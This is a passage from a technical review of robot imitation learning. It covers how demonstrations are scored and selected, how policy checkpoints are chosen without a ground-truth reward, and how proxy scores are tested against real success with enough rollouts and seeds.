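Labeling mistakes that depend on what the robot did are worse than random ones. A reward model such as Robometer, which gave higher average scores to grasping the wrong object than to real success, would label some failures as successes. CUPID would then credit the demonstrations that led the policy to the wrong object and keep them. Running the policy more often would make CUPID's estimates more precise but would not reduce this error.

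### Noise and interactions

Each rollout gets a single label. If a policy performs 199 good actions and then drops the nut, all 200 actions get the same −1, and the 199 good ones look harmful until enough successful rollouts containing similar actions cancel the penalty. This is a known weakness of the log-derivative estimator in reinforcement learning. Agia and colleagues argue that it matters less when selecting demonstrations, because helpful demonstrations only have to rank above harmful ones.

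They tested how many rollouts the ranking needs. The results settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on lifting and the nut task, and after 50 to 100 on the two-arm task, where selection helped most. However, they measured only the average skill label of the selected demonstrations in this test and did not train new policies. Since their main result was that higher labels need not mean better policies, the test shows when the selection stops changing, but not how many rollouts the best policy requires.

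DataMIL's scores are noisy for a different reason. A single step among millions has almost no measurable effect on a policy, so Dass and colleagues score groups of steps. On five LIBERO tasks, groups of 15 steps gave better policies than whole demonstrations, because the method could keep the good part of a demonstration. On the much larger collection used for the real robots, scores for such short groups were too noisy, and whole demonstrations worked better.

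All the scores add up the effects of individual demonstrations. If two recordings show the same rare recovery, an exact leave-one-out score is near zero for each, and a filter may drop both. DataMIL's regression errs the other way. When each training subset contains a random tenth of the data, about 95% of the subsets that contain either recording contain only one, so both get nearly full credit and the selection may keep a redundant copy. Agia and colleagues note that ignoring interactions can reduce the gain when the selected set is large. Scores could include the effects of pairs, but 300 demonstrations form 44,850 pairs, too many to estimate realistically from 100 rollouts.

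### Dependence on the policy

An influence score describes the effect of a demonstration on one policy, trained in one way and tested in one set of conditions, so a team that changes its network may need new scores. For the knot and bin tasks, Agia and colleagues examined this by fine-tuning π0, the general-purpose robot model, on the data that CUPID had selected for a small diffusion policy.

The selected data improved π0 considerably on both tasks. Pretraining on many robots and tasks had not made π0 robust to erratic demonstrations or kept it from using the unreliable way of moving the bin. Agia and colleagues suggest that a team could score its data with a small policy that takes little compute to train, then train a large policy on the selected data. This should work best when a demonstration would harm any policy trained on it, as one showing a brittle strategy would.

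π0 did better than the diffusion policy on the unselected data but about the same or slightly worse on the selected data, so part of the benefit of selection seems to have been specific to the policy that produced the scores.

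## Choosing among trained policies without the ground-truth reward

After choosing its data, a team still has to choose a policy. A training run saves a series of checkpoints, and most teams repeat the run with different hyperparameters, settings they fix before training, such as the learning rate. The choice matters because policies trained on the same demonstrations can range from near-total failure to success in most rollouts.

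Simulation studies usually run every candidate policy and keep the one with the highest ground-truth reward. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) objected that a team with such a reward could train on it directly with reinforcement learning and would not need imitation. Tuning this way uses information that would be missing in practice. They accept that a person can sometimes judge success, but their study concerns tasks where such judgments are unavailable, too expensive or likely to bias the choice.

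Choosing by the true reward also inflates results. On a hammering task, cloned policies with settings chosen this way scored 24% higher than the demonstrations they copied. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this gap to the selection process.

### Proxies for the true return

Their study covered behavior cloning, adversarial imitation and primal Wasserstein imitation. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's and rewards the policy for fooling it. Primal Wasserstein imitation rewards the policy for staying close to the demonstrator's states and actions. In five of the nine simulated tasks, a body walks, runs or hops, and in the other four, a robot hand handles an object. The demonstrations came from trained policies, so the results do not show how well the proxies work with human demonstrators of uneven skill.

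For each algorithm and task, the team trained 500 agents, with five seeds for each of 100 combinations of settings. They simulated a practitioner who tries 25 of the 100 combinations, picks the policy with the best proxy score and then learns its true return. They repeated this simulation 100 times for each of four proxies.

| Proxy | What it measures | Needs rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Gap between the policy's and the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrated states | No |
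| State divergence | Distance between the states the policy visits and those in the demonstrations | Yes |
| Novelty | Prediction error of a network trained only on demonstrated states, which is larger in unfamiliar ones | Yes |
| Imitation return | Total of the reward that the imitation algorithm itself constructs | Yes |

State divergence is a Wasserstein distance. For two sets of $n$ states, it is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing them off:

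$$W=\min_{\sigma}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert s_i-s'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert$$

This proxy was the best for every algorithm. Using it to select both the algorithm and the settings produced policies that achieved about the same return as the demonstrator. Action error selected worse policies, although in some cases they reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's return. Novelty worked well on the walking tasks and less well on the hand tasks. Imitation return was usually a worse proxy than action error. On the hand tasks, all three algorithms performed much worse when a proxy replaced the true return.

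Even where behavior cloning was not the best algorithm, action error also favored it over the others, because cloning minimizes that same error during training.

State divergence has a weakness with human data: it favors policies that resemble the demonstrators, even in their mistakes. In the earlier nut example, a policy that always grasps the handle never reaches the states in which operators had dropped the nut, so it diverges more from the demonstrations than a clone that drops the nut as often as they did. The measure also needs the full state of the scene, or a good numerical summary of the camera images. Hussenot and colleagues list flawed demonstrations and image inputs as open problems.

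### Settings borrowed from another task

A team could instead tune its settings on a similar task that has a known reward. The table averages Hussenot and colleagues' results for individual pairs of tasks. A score of 0 is a random policy's return, and a score of 1 is the demonstrator's average return.

| Algorithm | Walking, tuned on the same task | Walking, tuned on another walking task | Hand, tuned on the same task | Hand, tuned on another hand task |
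|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.08 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Primal Wasserstein imitation | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Hyperparameters tuned on a different task lowered scores by between 0.17 and 0.49, and some individual drops were much larger. Adversarial imitation tuned on the one-legged hopper scored 0.12 on the four-legged ant, compared with 1.03 when tuned on the ant itself. Tuning on several tasks helped, but even tuning on all the other tasks in a group gave worse results than choosing hyperparameters by state divergence on the task of interest.

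In the paper's results, cloning settings tuned on a walking task averaged 0.85 on the hand tasks, while settings tuned on a hand task averaged 0.37 on the walking tasks. Settings therefore transferred well from the walking tasks to the hand tasks but not in the other direction, the reverse of the paper's written description.

### Held-out loss and success on the robot

Measuring state divergence requires rollouts, which take time on a physical robot. Many teams therefore use the loss on held-out demonstrations, which DataMIL also used to select data. This loss can be a very poor guide for choosing checkpoints. Mandlekar and colleagues trained behavior-cloned policies with memory on demonstrations by proficient people. On the nut task, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts, while the one with the lowest held-out loss succeeded in 2.7%. On the two-arm transport task, the figures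 were 64.0% and 0.7%. Success often kept rising while the held-out loss rose, and adding more held-out data did not help.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 human demonstrations of picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket, then compared held-out error with the results of 930 rollouts on a low-cost robot arm. For diffusion policies and SmolVLA, a small pretrained model, held-out loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions they output stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Their loss measures how well the network repairs a demonstration corrupted with noise, averaged over all noise levels, and a network can get worse at this on unfamiliar recordings while its final actions improve. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through.

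Action error was a better guide to when to stop training, but it added little to what Cowling already knew about the policies. For ACT, one of the policy types, its rank correlation with success was −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. The number of training demonstrations alone would have produced −0.89. Among ACT policies trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation was +0.28, which was indistinguishable from zero. The other policy types showed the same pattern.

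Across policy types at 200 demonstrations, lower held-out error went with lower success. The diffusion policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. This mismatch arose partly because Cowling scored the policies over action sequences of different lengths, but mainly because the arm never moved from its rest position in 96% of those rollouts. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. They can even hide it, because recordings often begin with a moment of stillness, which a policy that never moves predicts perfectly. When Cowling cut the idle openings from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while held-out error got slightly worse.

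Among rollouts in which the arm moved, SmolVLA's action error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and the larger pretrained model π0.5 had nearly equal errors, and they succeeded in 71% and 73% of those rollouts. Over all rollouts, they succeeded in 38% and 73%. These results come from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the recordings, which contributed to the failures to start.

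### Scoring only the moments that matter

Held-out error also counts every moment of a recording equally. Dass and colleagues had partly addressed this by giving extra weight to the states just before a grasp. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to mark the segments where precision matters, such as grasping and insertion, and measured error only in those segments. They also smoothed the policy's predictions as the robot would during a rollout, and allowed small differences in timing.

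Over 27 policies in simulation, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. The policies fell into six groups, each varying one design choice. Choosing by this measure gave the most successful policy in every group, which would happen by chance about once in 9,000 tries if the groups were independent. Choosing by squared error gave an architecture with a success rate 25.8 percentage points below the best. Among policies trained on different amounts of data, lower squared error went with lower success, and choosing by it gave a policy 9.2 points below the best.

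Excluding the idle frames would remove the advantage they gave Cowling's motionless policies. It would still not test whether a policy starts moving, because the marked segments begin after the demonstrator has moved.

### How RACE ranks checkpoints

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) addresses two other faults of average error. Average error penalizes small deviations that a robot could correct, and it still credits good predictions made after a mistake that would have ended the attempt.

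RACE scores a checkpoint on held-out successful recordings. At each step $t$, let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. A threshold $\eta_t$ comes from how much the recorded actions differ from each other in similar states, so it is tight where people agree and loose where they do not. With a single type of action, the score for a step is

$$w_t=\exp\!\left(-\max\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\eta_t}-1,\,0\right)\right)$$

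Any deviation within the threshold scores 1. The score for a recording of $T$ steps is the average of a running product:

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{u=1}^{t}w_u$$

For example, take a recording of 10 steps in which every threshold is 1. Policy A copies the demonstrator except at step 3, where it deviates by 3. Policy B deviates by 1 at every step. Mean squared error is 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so it favors A. RACE gives B the higher score, 1 compared with 0.31 for A, because A's weight at step 3, $w_3=e^{-2}\approx0.14$, multiplies every later term.

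If A had made the same mistake at step 10, its total would be 0.91, even though dropping an object at the last moment also fails the task. The thresholds can also be too wide with mixed demonstrators. In the nut example, the threshold just above the nut could accept either grasp.

Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated two-arm tasks. Each task had 10 training runs with 12 checkpoints each, and they measured each checkpoint's success rate over 200 rollouts. The table shows how far the chosen checkpoint's success rate fell below the best one's, as a share of the gap between the run's best and worst checkpoints. The columns differ in the source of the 10 successful recordings used for scoring. Off-manifold norm is a recent measure of how far an action lies from any combination of the demonstrators' actions in nearby states.

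| Chosen by | Held-out demonstrations | Successful policy rollouts | Successful rollouts with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.082 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.146 | 0.164 | 0.276 |
| Held-out loss | 0.238 | 0.402 | 0.613 |
| Squared action error | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.288 |

Choosing by held-out loss did badly on only two of the eight tasks. It lost 0.981 on sorting cans and 0.698 on making coffee, close to picking the worst checkpoint. On the other six tasks, it lost 0.038 on average, compared with 0.073 for RACE. RACE's advantage is protection against occasional large losses, which is useful to a team that cannot tell in advance which tasks will cause them.

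RACE also has settings, such as how many similar states to compare. Its results in the table closely match those from settings tuned to each task, which gave an average loss of 0.090 over all tasks and sources. With one shared group of settings, the average loss was 0.135, still smaller than for the alternatives. Tuning the settings against success rates would require the ground truth that the score is meant to replace.

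Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 rollouts on a real robot arm to check the rankings. For a diffusion policy on three tasks, RACE's ranking of the checkpoints agreed with their actual success, while held-out loss and squared error ranked them roughly backwards. For a fine-tuned π0.5, the baselines did moderately well and RACE did better. Each task used 20 demonstrations for training and 30 for scoring. A team with only 50 demonstrations might gain more by training on most of them.

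RACE works best for making a shortlist. With held-out demonstrations, its top choice was the best checkpoint in 44% of the simulated runs, but its top five included the best one in 95%. Testing those five would take fewer than half as many rollouts as testing all 12.

### One reward in both jobs

All these proxies compare a policy with demonstrations. A learned reward model could score a policy's rollouts directly, but using the same model for training and judging makes the test circular. Suppose 10 policies all have a true success rate of 60%, and a reward model estimates each rate with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The highest of the 10 estimates averages about 75%, so a team that picks the policy with that estimate and reports it would overstate the policy's success rate by about 15 points on average.

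A second reward model with independent errors would on average estimate 60% for the chosen policy. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, it would still overestimate by about 8 points. Two models trained on the same videos may share many errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it can train the policy toward behavior that the reward model overrates.

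Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, used one learned reward both to train policies and to pick checkpoints. The reward is high when a network, which keeps learning during training, judges that the robot is one step away from a state in the demonstration. On three of five simulated walking tasks, the total learned reward rose and then fell, but the true return did not. They suggest that the network had become more accurate and so gave less reward by mistake.

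To correct for this, they divided the policy's total by the total the same network gave the demonstration at that point in training. Checkpoints chosen by this ratio were 2% to 4% below the best available, compared with 18% to 75% for behavior-cloning checkpoints chosen by training loss.

Dividing the policy's total by the demonstration's cancels errors that scale both by the same factor, but not errors that apply only to the policy's behavior. For example, if a reward model gives high scores for picking up the wrong object, a policy that does so still gets a high ratio, because the demonstration contains no such mistake.

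Held-out loss can be similarly circular when a team compares policies trained on different selections of data. As with DataMIL's proxy, held-out recordings from the unfiltered pool of nut demonstrations favor the policy that copies everyone's mixture of grasps. On recordings that passed the filter, the policy cloned from the clean demonstrations wins with a loss of zero. The choice of held-out recordings therefore decides which policy wins before either has attempted the task.

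## How to compare a proxy score with the ground truth

A fair test of a proxy changes only the rule that selects the training data and evaluates every resulting policy with the same ground-truth success check. The basic test compares policies trained on all the data, the proxy's selection and the oracle's selection. This can show whether the proxy did better or worse, but not why, because a selected subset differs from the full dataset in size, pace and mix of operators as well as in quality. Separating these causes requires more comparison groups.

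### The arms

In the table, $q$ is the kept fraction.

| Arm | Training data | What comparing it with the proxy arm shows |
|---|---|---|
| All data | Every demonstration | Whether selection was worth doing |
| Random | A random fraction $q$ | Whether the score carries useful information |
| Reversed | The lowest-scoring fraction $q$ | Whether the score has the right sign |
| Shortest | The shortest fraction $q$ | Whether the score does more than measure duration |
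| Balanced | The top fraction $q$ of each operator's recordings | Whether the score finds good recordings or only favors certain people |
| Oracle | The top fraction $q$ by ground-truth labels | How far the proxy falls short of privileged labels |

Each training run in the random arm should draw a new subset, since a single draw may be lucky. "Equal size" can mean an equal number of demonstrations or an equal number of steps. On the nut-and-rod task, the 75 shortest demonstrations hold about 12,000 steps, the same number as 45 random ones. Comparing them with 75 random demonstrations tests the filter as a team would apply it, while comparing them with 45 tests whether the selected steps are better than average steps.

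Testing a single kept fraction is not enough, because the best fraction depends on the score. In the earlier example, the best fraction was 31% for the oracle and 68% for a weak proxy, so a test at 25% would have made the proxy look useless. Running every arm at 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% avoids this, and the random arm's results at these sizes show how much discarding data hurts performance.

When good demonstrations are scarce, an oracle arm that keeps only successes can be much smaller than the other arms. Bassi's had fewer than half as many demonstrations as the others, so Bassi called it a ceiling rather than a matched condition. A matched oracle would add random failures until the arms were the same size, which is the best any score could do at that cutoff. The successes-only oracle shows what a team could gain from perfect labels and a free choice of cutoff. Researchers could run both oracles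 to distinguish a bad score from a bad cutoff.

### What to hold fixed

Every arm must use the same policy class, inputs and action format, since selecting by jerk helped one of Bassi's policies and not the other. The preprocessing must also be the same. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team found that choices such as data normalization often mattered more than changes to the architecture or algorithm. Normalization rescales the inputs and actions using percentiles of the training data, so filtering the data can change the scale as well as the content. Computing the percentiles once, from the full pool, keeps the scale the same in every arm.

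Training length is harder to equalize. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained policies on subsets of different sizes for the same number of steps, so the policies trained on 12 demonstrations saw each frame about 17 times as often as those trained on 200. One pretrained model stopped improving after 25 demonstrations, and Cowling could not tell whether it had reached its limit or needed more training. A filter that keeps a quarter of the data creates the same ambiguity, because at a fixed number of steps the policy sees each example four times as often as it would if trained on the full set.

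Arms of equal size share this effect, so comparing them is safe. To compare an arm with the full dataset, an experimenter can use random subsets to find a good training length for each dataset size, then train every arm of that size for that length.

Finally, the methods being compared should have access to the same information. If a proxy needs five clean reference demonstrations, every policy in the comparison should be able to train on those five. If it needs 100 labeled rollouts, as CUPID did, the report should count them as part of the data the proxy uses. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on improving robot policies from their own experience, fixes a common pool of experience before training the policies it compares. A learned reward model should also be trained on recordings outside the pool it will score, since it may have memorized its training recordings.

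### Duration, operators and task mix

The shortest-recordings arm shows whether a score works by measuring duration. To measure what a score adds beyond duration, an experimenter can sort the recordings into bands of similar length and keep the top fraction of each band. Cutting every recording to the same length is simpler but can remove the defects a score should detect. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, 91% of the defective demonstrations released the bowl before the cut at step 324. In the other 9%, the defect came after the cut, so no score could have detected it.

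Results from a few operators may not apply to others. The robomimic data come from six people, so a score that separates the tiers has been shown to work for only those six, even though it ranked 300 recordings. Similarly, the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that the number of objects, not the number of rollouts, matters for a claim about unseen objects. To support a claim about new operators, a team should fit the score on some people's recordings and test it on other people's.

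When a pool covers several tasks, ranking all the demonstrations together tends to favor whichever task scores highest, often the shortest or easiest. Ranking within each task keeps the mix of tasks constant. Results should also be reported separately for each task, because an average can hide a collapse like the one RynnValue's filter caused on the drawer task.

### Tuning on the test reward

A proxy is meant to replace the ground truth, so using ground-truth test results to choose its kept fraction, sign or threshold defeats the purpose of the test. It also inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy estimates is biased upward. If five kept fractions each get 200 rollouts and all have a true success rate of 50%, the highest measured rate averages about 54%. The proxy would then seem to gain about four points over a random arm evaluated with only one set of 200 rollouts.

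The remedy is to tune on one set of training runs and starting positions and report results from another. *PAVE* fixes its range of settings before anyone sees the test results, and does not change its defaults afterwards to match the best result. Cowling had to choose a training recipe using ten robot rollouts, and then left the pilot policy out of the main comparison. Of the recipe's other 200 rollouts, 170 used combinations of data and training seed that were not in the pilot.

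The other arms need the same tuning, because a proxy tried at four kept fractions has an advantage over a shortest-recordings arm tried at only one.

### When gap closed misleads

Studies often summarize a proxy's performance in a single number, the share of the oracle's advantage that it recovers:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}-J_{\text{all}}}{J_{\text{oracle}}-J_{\text{all}}}$$

In Bedi's test, the success rate was 3.3% with all the data, 93.3% with the oracle and 90.0% with trajectory alignment. Trajectory alignment therefore achieved $86.7/90$, or 96%, of the oracle's improvement over using all the data. This percentage is informative because the oracle's improvement was large, at 90 percentage points.

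Gap closed fails when the oracle is not an upper bound. On the nut task, Sojib and colleagues measured 87% for all the data and 85% for the oracle, which was the best half by operator tier. A proxy whose policy reached 89% therefore has a gap closed of $2/(-2)$, or −100%, while a worse proxy whose policy fell to 77% has $(-10)/(-2)$, or +500%. When a proxy beats an oracle that outperforms all the data, as CUPID's blended score sometimes did, gap closed exceeds 100%.

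A small gap between the oracle and the full dataset makes the gap-closed ratio unreliable, even when the gap has the right sign. Suppose the success rate is 80% with all the data, 84% with the oracle's selection and 82% with the proxy's, each measured over 200 rollouts. The proxy then closes 50% of the gap. But the standard error of the oracle's four-point lead is 3.8 points, so the true lead could easily be zero or eight points, and the ratio could be almost anything.

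Averaging the ratio of achieved to possible gain over tasks can be misleading, because a task with little possible gain counts as much as one with a lot. If a proxy gains 20 of a possible 40 points on one task and loses 2 points on another where it could have gained 2, the ratios are 50% and −100%, and their average is −25%. In total, the proxy has gained 18 of the 42 available points, or 43%.

It is safer to report the differences in percentage points, with intervals, and to add gap closed only where the oracle's lead is several times its standard error. The comparison should also include the proxy's lead over random selection. On the nut task, selecting by length beat random selection but not the full set, so gap closed alone would not show that length carried useful information.

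### What injected defects can show

Injecting a known fault into clean demonstrations gives the experimenter exact labels and control over how common the fault is. This is a good way to test whether a score detects that kind of error and whether removing the error repairs the policy. The experimenter can also run a dose-response test, raising the share of faulty recordings to see when the policy fails.

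Bedi's test used an 80% share of faulty recordings to get a strong signal. Bedi estimates that the share in typical real pipelines is 20% to 40% and warns that both the gains and the order of the methods could change there. The test also shows two ways that injecting faults can favor a score. First, the faulty recordings ran to the time limit, and most of the scores could detect this side effect without detecting the dropped bowl. Second, Bedi designed the gripper-timing score specifically to find the injected fault, which a team facing unknown faults could not do.

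Injecting faults into demonstrations cannot show which faults people make, how often they make them, or whether a score can rank successful demonstrations of uneven quality. A score that passes an injection test is worth testing on human data.

### Artificial and human demonstrators

Many imitation studies use trained policies or scripted controllers as demonstrators to avoid the cost of recording humans. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested whether conclusions from such data carry over to human demonstrations. The team trained over 500,000 agents on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks, using one program with more than 50 adjustable design choices. All the agents learned by adversarial imitation, which rewards a policy for behavior that a classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's.

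Two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, had demonstrations from both humans and a trained agent. For several design choices, the best option differed between the two sources. $D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator.

| Design choice | Best with trained-agent demonstrations | Best with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ |
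| What the classifier sees | States and actions | States only |
| Limits on classifier overfitting | Less benefit | More benefit |

Orsini and colleagues offer an explanation for the first row. With an ideal classifier, the reward $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ trains the policy to minimize a divergence that becomes infinite if the policy does anything the demonstrator never did. The other reward corresponds to a divergence that never exceeds $\ln 2$. People pause to think and end a recording when they judge the task complete, whereas the simulated policy always ran for 200 steps. The policy may therefore be unable to match the demonstrations exactly, in which case a bounded penalty for small mismatches would help.

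"What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?" concludes that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tuned on them may not work well with human data. This conclusion rests on two tasks with 11 demonstrations each, and it concerns adversarial imitation, not behavioral cloning. Some of the human hammering demonstrations also had low returns and were probably failures, so the human and artificial demonstrations differed in quality as well as source. Still, the results show that the source of the demonstrations can change which method performs best. The tests of state divergence, DataMIL's held-out loss and Bedi's scores all used artificial demonstrators, so their rankings need to be checked on human demonstrations.

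### How many rollouts

If a policy's true success rate is $p$, the rate measured over $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the difference between two arms with similar rates, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (80% power) when that difference is about 2.8 standard errors. The following figures apply this rule to success rates near 50%.

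| Rollouts per arm | Standard error of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 points | More than 50 points |
| 25 | 14 points | About 40 points |
| 50 | 10 points | About 28 points |
| 100 | 7 points | About 20 points |
| 200 | 5 points | About 14 points |
| 385 | 3.6 points | About 10 points |

The last row comes from the sample-size formula for two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

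$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For success rates of 50% and 60%, this is $7.85\times0.49/0.01$, or about 385 rollouts per arm. Cowling's tests allowed 30 seconds per attempt and 20 seconds to reset the scene. At that pace, two arms would take almost 11 hours.

Most robot studies fall far short of this. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 recent papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Several reward-model trials used 10 or 12 rollouts per arm. The TRI LBM Team used 50 rollouts per policy and task on real robots and 200 in simulation, and warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

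The team's protocol also reduces bias. Every policy runs from the same starting scene, in random order, before the next scene is set up, and the evaluator does not know which policy is running. A recheck of about 27% of the real rollouts found disagreements over success in 2.3% of those rechecked. Errors this rare do little harm unless they favor one policy, and blinding helps prevent that.

Testing both policies on the same scenes also allows a paired test, which uses only the scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference, compared with about 90 independent rollouts per policy for success rates of 50% and 70%. The smaller number implies that the policies disagree on about 30% of scenes. If the scene has little effect on the outcome, they will disagree more often and pairing will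 reduce the number of rollouts by less. When Cowling tested the same policies twice on the same ten placements, 40 of 120 outcomes changed, compared with the 44 expected if placement had no effect, so pairing would have helped little.

### Rollout noise and seed noise

More rollouts give a more precise success rate for one trained policy. A proxy, however, is a method for choosing data, and training again on the same selection gives a different policy. If true success rates vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the average over $S$ seeds with $R$ rollouts each has variance

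$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{SR}$$

Raising $R$ shrinks only the second term. Take $\sigma_s=8$ points, $p=50\%$ and a budget of 600 rollouts per arm.

| Seeds × rollouts | Standard error of the difference between arms |
|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 11.7 points |
| 3 × 200 | 7.1 points |
| 10 × 60 | 4.6 points |
| 30 × 20 | 3.5 points |

Treating the 600 rollouts as independent would give a standard error of 2.9 points in every row. With this much seed noise, detecting a 10-point difference takes at least ten seeds per arm, even with unlimited rollouts.

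Seed noise varies between policy types. Two of Cowling's diffusion policies, trained on the same 100 demonstrations and differing only in seed, succeeded in 6 of 10 and 0 of 20 rollouts. The pretrained model π0.5 showed no detectable differences between training runs. The TRI LBM Team states that its intervals cover the randomness of rollouts but not of training, so they support claims about particular trained policies.

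The seed should therefore be the unit of analysis. *Intercepting the Future* (2026), a study of robots handling moving objects, ran 100 rollouts for each of five seeds and computed standard errors from the five seed averages, not the 500 individual rollouts. The same reasoning applies when rollouts depend on each other. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory, each job starts from the state the previous job left, so the paper recommends treating the whole run as the unit or modeling the dependence.

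### Intervals, checkpoints and multiple comparisons

A bootstrap interval is a simple way to express this uncertainty. The experimenter resamples the seeds in each arm with replacement, recomputes the difference, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the differences. The resampling must use whole seeds, because drawing individual rollouts would leave out the variation in training. With three seeds per arm, though, each arm has only ten distinct resamples and the interval is too narrow. An interval based on the t-distribution is safer in that case because it multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96.

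Reporting only the best checkpoint can inflate success rates. Bassi evaluated eight checkpoints per run, with 50 rollouts each, and reported the best result. If all eight are equally good, this overstates a 36% success rate by about 10 points and a 90% rate by about 6, which shrinks the gap between a weak condition and a strong one. Bassi also recomputed every comparison using the average over the eight evaluations, which changed one conclusion. Under the diffusion policy, the p-value for the deficit of TED-selected data relative to unselected data fell from $0.11$ to $0.011$. Averaging over a fixed set of late checkpoints avoids the bias, and fixing that set in advance prevents choosing checkpoints by their results.

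Testing several proxies raises the chance of a false discovery. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real effects, at least one will look significant about a third of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Bassi's eight comparisons therefore had a threshold of 0.00625, so the harm from selecting by path length, at $p=0.0071$, was not statistically significant. At that threshold, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 627 rollouts per arm instead of 385, which is a reason to name one main comparison beforehand.

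### Stopping early without cheating

An experimenter who runs 50 rollouts, sees an unclear result and adds 50 more has two chances to find a difference by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that this invalidates an ordinary test. They propose a sequential test that allows a check after every pair of rollouts. The evaluator fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. This test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

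A later method, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial credit, such as the share of subtasks completed. It keeps a running number that starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts with scores $r_0$ (baseline) and $r_1$ (new policy), both between 0 and 1, it updates

$$X\leftarrow X\,\big[1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big]$$

where $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier results. The test declares the new policy better when $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the bracket averages at most 1, and a number that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. With $\xi=0.5$, each win multiplies $X$ by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5, so eight wins without a loss are enough. On existing evaluation data, this method cut the number of rollouts by up to 70% compared with fixed-size tests.

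Used this way, both tests compare two trained policies and do not account for seed noise. The second test could include it by treating each newly trained pair of policies as one observation, because a seed's average success rate also lies between 0 and 1.

### A worked design

Suppose a team wants to know whether a learned reward model can choose training data for the nut-and-rod task. The pool is the 300 human demonstrations by six operators. The model was trained on other tasks, so it has seen none of these recordings. Every demonstration succeeded, so a success check cannot rank them. The oracle arm instead ranks them by operator tier, breaking ties at random. The team evaluates the policies with the simulator's success check.

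The hypothesis is that policies trained on the reward model's selection succeed more often than policies trained on all 300 demonstrations. The team decides that a gain of 5 points would justify the extra work.

**Tuning.** The team chooses a training length for each dataset size by training on random subsets of 75, 150, 225 and 270 demonstrations and on the full set. It then tries the same four subset sizes with every selection rule, using three seeds each and testing from starting positions that it will not use again. It records the best size for each rule. Suppose this is half the data for every rule.

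**Main experiment.** Six arms (all data, random, reward model, shortest, balanced and oracle) get 16 new seeds each. Every policy gets 200 rollouts from new starting positions, 20 from each of the last ten checkpoints. The number of seeds assumes success rates near 80% and $\sigma_s=4$ points, so that one seed's average has a variance of $0.04^2+0.16/200=0.0024$. A 5-point difference with 80% power then needs

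$$S=\frac{7.85\times2\times0.0024}{0.05^2}\approx15$$

seeds per arm, plus one because the team must estimate the variance. If tuning shows that $\sigma_s$ is 8 points, the requirement rises to about 46 seeds. The planned experiment takes 96 policies and 19,200 rollouts, which is practical in simulation but would occupy a physical robot for 11 days without a break.

**Decision rule.** The main comparison is the reward model against all the data, with a 95% interval.

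- If the whole interval is above zero, the team adopts the reward model's selection.
- If the whole interval is below 5 points, the team trains on everything.
- Otherwise the result is undecided, and the team keeps training on everything until it can afford a new experiment.

With 16 seeds, the interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. A reward model with no real benefit would pass about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true gain of 5 points would pass about 80% of the time.

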